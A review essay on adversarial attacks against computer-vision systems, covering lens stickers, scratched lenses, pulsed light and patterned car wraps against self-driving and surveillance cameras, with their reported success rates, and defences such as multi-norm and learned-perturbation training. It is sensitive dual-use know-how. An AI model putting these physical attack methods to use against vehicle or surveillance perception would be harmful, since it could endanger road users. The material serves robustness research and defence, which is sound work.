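In 2024, *Adversarial Camera Patch*, by Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues, removed the need for access to the model's internals. The attacker sees only the detector's labels and confidence scores, and uses them to adjust a single translucent strip. Against a detector of Chinese traffic signs, the strip succeeded in 78% and 96% of frames in two indoor tests. The success rate for the outdoor test is 83.31% in the paper's text but 88.31% in its results table.

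These rates are hard to interpret without a randomly placed strip for comparison. In the digital tests, the widest and most opaque strips succeeded after 1.23 tries on average, so almost any such strip would work, probably because it covers so much of the sign. Narrower, fainter strips took dozens of tries, so the search probably matters more for them. Tiliwalidi and colleagues also list a 73.26% physical success rate for the 2019 camera sticker. This is the share of video frames to which ResNet-50 gave any wrong label, including frames it might have misclassified without a sticker.

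A more recent attack, described in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), uses small scratches on a lens or its protective cover instead of a sticker. When a bright light such as a car's headlight hits a scratch, a streak appears near the light in the picture. Models that estimate distance from a single picture then misjudge how far away the car is. Unlike the sticker's dots, the streak appears only when there is a bright light, and an inspector could mistake the scratch for ordinary wear.

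He and colleagues compared optimised scratches with random ones. On one model at night, random scratches shifted the estimated distance by 3% on average, while optimised scratches made cars seem 32% closer or 23% farther away. On scenes and vehicles not used in the search, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the model and the conditions. In a physical test with an approaching car, the strongest daytime effect raised an estimate from about 20 metres to about 26. At night with the car's lights off, the same scratched covers changed the average estimate by less than 2%.

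### Tests on commercial systems

A classifier that runs on single frames is very different from a finished product. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving car sensors, lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

Zolfi and colleagues tested plain colour films, with no optimised pattern, on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign from the driver-assistance system, and a cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green. In the webcam tests, similar films also made the detector miss more than 80% of all other objects, so using them is more like blocking the camera than applying the 2019 sticker.

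*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. The attacks reached 100% success against certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so hiding it in most frames isn't enough.

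This memory affects how to interpret the camera-sticker results. In all five of Li and colleagues' videos, the target label was more common than the correct one, so a system that took the most frequent label would get every video wrong. A system that keeps the first correct detection would need only one correctly classified frame, and at least 19% of the frames in each video were classified correctly. Zolfi and colleagues noticed that their detector usually found the stop sign, but late, which leaves a car less time to brake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time without changing the complete driving system's behavior.

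Tests on commercial cameras in 2026 had more success, though they used other methods and often had easier goals. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at cameras that merge several exposures of different lengths into one picture. The pulses reach some exposures more than others, and the merged picture can be darker even though the attacker has added light. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro came out extremely dark, as did a third of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera switched to its low-visibility response in all ten trials of the attack, but in none with steady light or randomly timed flashes. On a stationary comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames. An attacker can spoil pictures this way but can't choose the label a classifier gives them.

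Stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views, are also vulnerable. In *Illusion of Depth* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a commercial ZED2 camera. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. When He and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away, and the clean second lens did not correct the error.

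There is less evidence on deployed surveillance cameras. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock licence-plate camera at the Def Con hacking conference. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), the camera recorded the vehicle but apparently did not classify it as a car. This was a single test, and the pattern was on the car, not the lens. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that fools one model often fails against others.

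### Defences

Li and colleagues tested no defence. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate because applying the dot model to training pictures takes little computation, but the results for scratches are discouraging. When He and colleagues trained a model against their scratches, they could still fool it by searching for new ones. Software that removes lens flare reduced the errors but risked deleting real parts of the scene, and ordinary image enhancement sometimes made the errors larger. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path itself.

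Existing tamper alarms mainly detect cruder interference. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a monitor for surveillance cameras that detects when something covers the lens and hides the picture's texture, or when the brightness changes abruptly. On one public dataset, it caught 67% of the tampering it was designed for and 1.6% of other kinds. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of normal video. It would probably miss a sticker with a few faint dots, which leaves most of the texture visible.

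Software should find a sticker more easily by comparing many frames. The dots stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind them, so averaging enough frames from a moving car should show them as fixed blurs. The same check would probably miss a scratch, because its streak appears only under bright light and moves with the light source.

Domeke and colleagues defend against pulsed light by comparing the exposures before the camera merges them and discarding any that are inconsistent with the rest. In a simulated night-time test, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, rejected no clean ones, and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. They could not test it inside the commercial cameras they had attacked because the cameras' image-processing software is proprietary.

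## Must realistic threat models go beyond norm bounds?

The two 2019 papers are part of a wider argument that protection against norm-bounded changes is not enough. Several papers from Kolter's group contain parts of this argument, though none sets out the whole of it. A claim of robustness holds only for the perturbation set it was made for, and Lp balls leave out many changes that people ignore. Real attackers are limited by physics and access rather than by a norm, so defences need to cover other perturbation sets too.

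Wong and colleagues call Lp balls convenient but "by no means a comprehensive description" of what an attacker might do. Li and colleagues consider it "crucial" to fit the threat model to physical data. Wong and Kolter make the most direct case for going beyond norm bounds. They note that the most successful defences work only for changes that someone can define mathematically, and that many real changes are almost impossible to define that way.

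There is good evidence that robustness to one set of perturbations may not extend to others. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained an MNIST classifier against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. It kept 90.3% accuracy under L∞ attacks of that size, but only 4.2% under L1 attacks of radius 10. They say there is "no principled reason" to expect a defence to work outside the set it was built for.

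### The one-pixel shift

It is also true that Lp balls leave out harmless changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that people hardly notice when a picture shifts by one pixel, though for most pictures the change is large in any Lp norm. Wong and colleagues used the same kind of shift to motivate the Wasserstein ball, so their ball should contain it.

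Locus Lab's best-known Wasserstein result on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.1, which is too small to allow a one-pixel shift of the whole image, a Wasserstein distance of 1. Within that radius, an attacker could blend 90% of the original image with 10% of the shifted one, which would add a faint ghost to each edge.

The CIFAR-10 attack searched only up to a radius of 0.53, so none of the balls in that experiment contained the full shift. The MNIST search went up to a radius of 2, which is large enough. But Hu and colleagues point out that the 5-by-5 transport plans rule out shifts of more than two pixels, whatever the radius.

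Hu and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein cost of several ordinary changes, and tested whether adversarial training on Wasserstein examples helps a model to withstand them. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Average cost | Standard model | Wasserstein-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Translation, 5% of width | 1.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation, 20% of width | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
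| Rotation, 5° | 0.8 | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 20° | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3-pixel kernel | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7-pixel kernel | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Even the smallest of these changes is eight times the budget of 0.1. Training clearly helped with blur, and somewhat with the largest rotation. It did not help with translation, but the standard model already handled translation well. On MNIST, the trained model did worse than the standard one on every change except the largest translation, where it was one point better.

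The smallest blur and a 5° rotation change the image by the same Wasserstein distance, so the size of the ball can't explain why training helped against blur but not rotation. A more likely reason is that the attack used in training relies on entropy regularization, which spreads each pixel's mass to its neighbours, much as blurring does.

Hu and colleagues suggest that better defences at larger radii might eventually cover these changes. They also suggest making the set more specific, since translations, rotations and lens distortions all move neighbouring pixels in similar ways. One could limit how much the movement varies across the picture:

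Σ_ij Π_ij ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σ_ij Π_ij (j − i)‖²,

where i and j now stand for pixel positions. For a shift of the whole picture this variance is zero, however far the picture moves, because all the mass moves in the same direction by the same amount. The difficulty is that the limit is not convex. A one-pixel shift to the left and a one-pixel shift to the right both have zero variance, but the average of the two plans sends half the mass each way and has a variance of 1. The existing projection methods need a set in which the average of two allowed plans is also allowed.

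The one-pixel shift is a fair objection to Lp balls, but it doesn't justify preferring the Wasserstein ball at the sizes tested on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a "significant gap" remains in defining general classes of adversarial examples.

### What real attackers would do

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that few real attackers need to keep their changes small. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed the same attacker, who receives a random picture and may alter it only within an Lp ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

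Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, but viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how little a norm-based defence may help against such attackers by testing the leading MNIST defence of the time, which protected against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no access to the model's internals. It took a median of six tries to make the model misclassify the digit.

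An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier, so their value depends on how often attackers appear. In one example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model does better overall than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

We can do the same calculation for the Wasserstein defence, using Wu and colleagues' results with exact projection at radius 0.005. The standard CIFAR-10 model is 13.1 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained model from 2019 on unaltered pictures, but 38.8 points less accurate under attack. The adversarially trained model is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 25% of the pictures.

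This objection supports the conclusion that defences need other sets, but it also applies to the Wasserstein ball. Wong and colleagues chose that ball because it reflects changes a classifier should ignore, not because some attacker is limited by mass times distance. The camera sticker involves a more definite attacker, someone who can reach the lens. But that person could also cover or smear the lens, so the sticker makes sense only if the attacker wants a particular wrong label or needs the camera to seem normal. A realistic threat model has to consider which attack someone would choose, as well as which are possible.

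### The norm ball as a test case

Defenders of Lp balls can answer that nobody meant them to be realistic. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the standard Lp test in 2014 intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. One of those researchers, Ian Goodfellow, also co-wrote the 2018 critique, and in a note there he defends research on small-norm changes as basic research that may later matter for security.

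The norm ball is also practical because a small enough change doesn't affect the correct label, so a computer can score an attack without a person checking what the altered picture shows.

Solutions to one kind of attack have mostly failed to carry over to others, as the MNIST results above suggest. The evidence on ordinary image damage is more favourable. Maini and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on pictures with added noise, blur and compression. A standard model was 66.0% accurate, compared with 75.0% for one trained against L∞ attacks and 82.7% for one trained against L2 attacks. Training against L1 attacks lowered accuracy to 57.8%.

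Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within an Lp ball as necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. That is reasonable if the attacker can edit image files, but Lp robustness isn't necessary under every threat model. An attacker limited to blurred dots on a lens can't produce the fine patterns of an L∞ attack, so a model could withstand all such stickers and still fail the L∞ test.

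### Combining several balls

If one set is too narrow, an obvious solution is to train against several. Maini and colleagues trained against the union of an L∞, an L2 and an L1 ball, so the attacker may use any picture in at least one of the three.

Earlier methods ran a separate PGD attack for each norm, then trained the model on the most damaging result or on all of them. Maini and colleagues instead built a single attack, multi steepest descent. At each step, it computes one candidate per norm by moving in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm and projecting onto that norm's ball. It then continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so it can switch norms from one step to the next.

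The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
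| Most damaging of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training with the combined attack gave the best overall protection, and L∞ accuracy was only about three points lower than with training for L∞ alone. Testing with a single attack can overstate robustness. The L1-only model was 69.1% accurate against L1 PGD, but other L1 attacks, including some that don't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 7.9%.

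A union still covers only the sets that someone has thought to include, and the list of possible sets has no natural end. All three balls here are norm balls, so they leave out the camera sticker and, for most pictures, the one-pixel shift. Each new set also adds a candidate to every step of the attack, which for a Wasserstein ball would mean another slow projection.

### Learning the set from examples

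Wong and Kolter's answer in 2020 was to learn the perturbation set from data. They start with pairs of pictures (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene in fog or under a different lamp. From these pairs they train a generator g, a network that takes a picture and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed picture. The perturbation set is then

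S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The norm ball still applies, but to the code z instead of the pixels. This makes the set easy to use, because PGD can search over z with a simple projection, and existing L2 defences, including randomized smoothing, can also work on the codes.

A learned set might miss the real changes, so Wong and Kolter define two tests of its quality. The necessary subset property requires S(x) to contain a picture within a small distance δ of the real changed picture x̃. The sufficient likelihood property requires the generator to give x̃ at least a certain probability, averaged over randomly drawn codes, so that random samples resemble real changes.

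Wong and Kolter's generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network compresses the difference between x and x̃ into a range of likely codes, and the generator rebuilds x̃ from x and a code in that range. A penalty keeps these codes close to the ones that a third network predicts from x alone. Wong and Kolter prove that if the rebuilding error and the penalty are both low enough, the learned set has both properties.

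Neither property ensures that the set contains only harmless changes. The set of all possible pictures would pass the necessary subset test but be useless as a threat model. The radius ε has to keep the set reasonable, and Wong and Kolter choose it using the codes of real examples.

They first tried the method on MNIST with changes that can be defined exactly, such as rotations, and then on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. In the table, "new damage" means three kinds absent from training. The last column gives accuracy under attack within the learned set, at a radius that covers half of the real examples.

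| Training | Unaltered | Known damage | New damage | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| On damaged pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Against attacks in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

The last column favours models trained on the learned set, since the attack searches that same set. Training on the learned set also gave the best results on new damage, which is a fairer test. Nearly all of that gain came from the generator's random samples, and adversarial training added only 0.3 points.

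The last experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point in the picture. Under the strongest lighting attack, adversarial training in the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under ordinary lighting changes, training on the photographs did better, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7% for adversarial training.

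Someone has to collect the pairs, and the set can only reflect the kinds of change in them. Collecting pairs is practical for fog or lighting, but harder for an attack nobody has seen yet. Li and colleagues had already done something similar on a small scale when they fitted their dot formula to photographs of 50 real dots. They wrote the formula by hand and needed data only for its parameters, whereas Wong and Kolter's generator also has to learn what form the change takes.

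### Attacks nobody has listed

Any list of perturbation sets will be incomplete, so another approach is to test defences against attacks that were absent from training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against such attacks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, go further and treat defence as continual maintenance. A developer releases a model that withstands the known attacks, then has a limited time to update it when someone publishes a new attack. The developer accepts a higher error rate until that deadline, but afterwards the model must withstand the old and new attacks equally well.

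The simplest update is to train the existing model briefly on the new attack, but this weakens its protection against earlier ones. Dai and colleagues prove that how far two attacks can move a model's raw class scores limits the difference in its loss under them. They therefore add a training penalty on that movement. In a sequence of L2, spatial-distortion and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the three by 5.48 points.

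The proof gives less assurance about a truly new attack, because the limit also depends on how far that attack moves the scores, which nobody can measure in advance. Dai and colleagues tested 12 attack types, nine of which were not Lp attacks, but they did not test Wasserstein attacks or lens stickers.

Removing the norm bound also makes it harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, study "unrestricted" attacks, which may recolour an object or redraw part of the picture. They count an attack as successful only if the model mislabels the altered picture, people still give it its original label, and people rate it as hardly more modified than a real picture. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks they tested failed the last requirement, including three that used image generators. That failure would not matter to an attacker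 like the boxing pirate, whose viewers don't mind obvious changes.

Norm balls are still common despite these alternatives. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a defence paper from November, still defines an adversarial perturbation as a change within an Lp ball. Rando and colleagues consider even this limited problem largely unsolved. They also argue that attacks on language models are harder to study because no comparable bound exists, which makes defences hard to compare.
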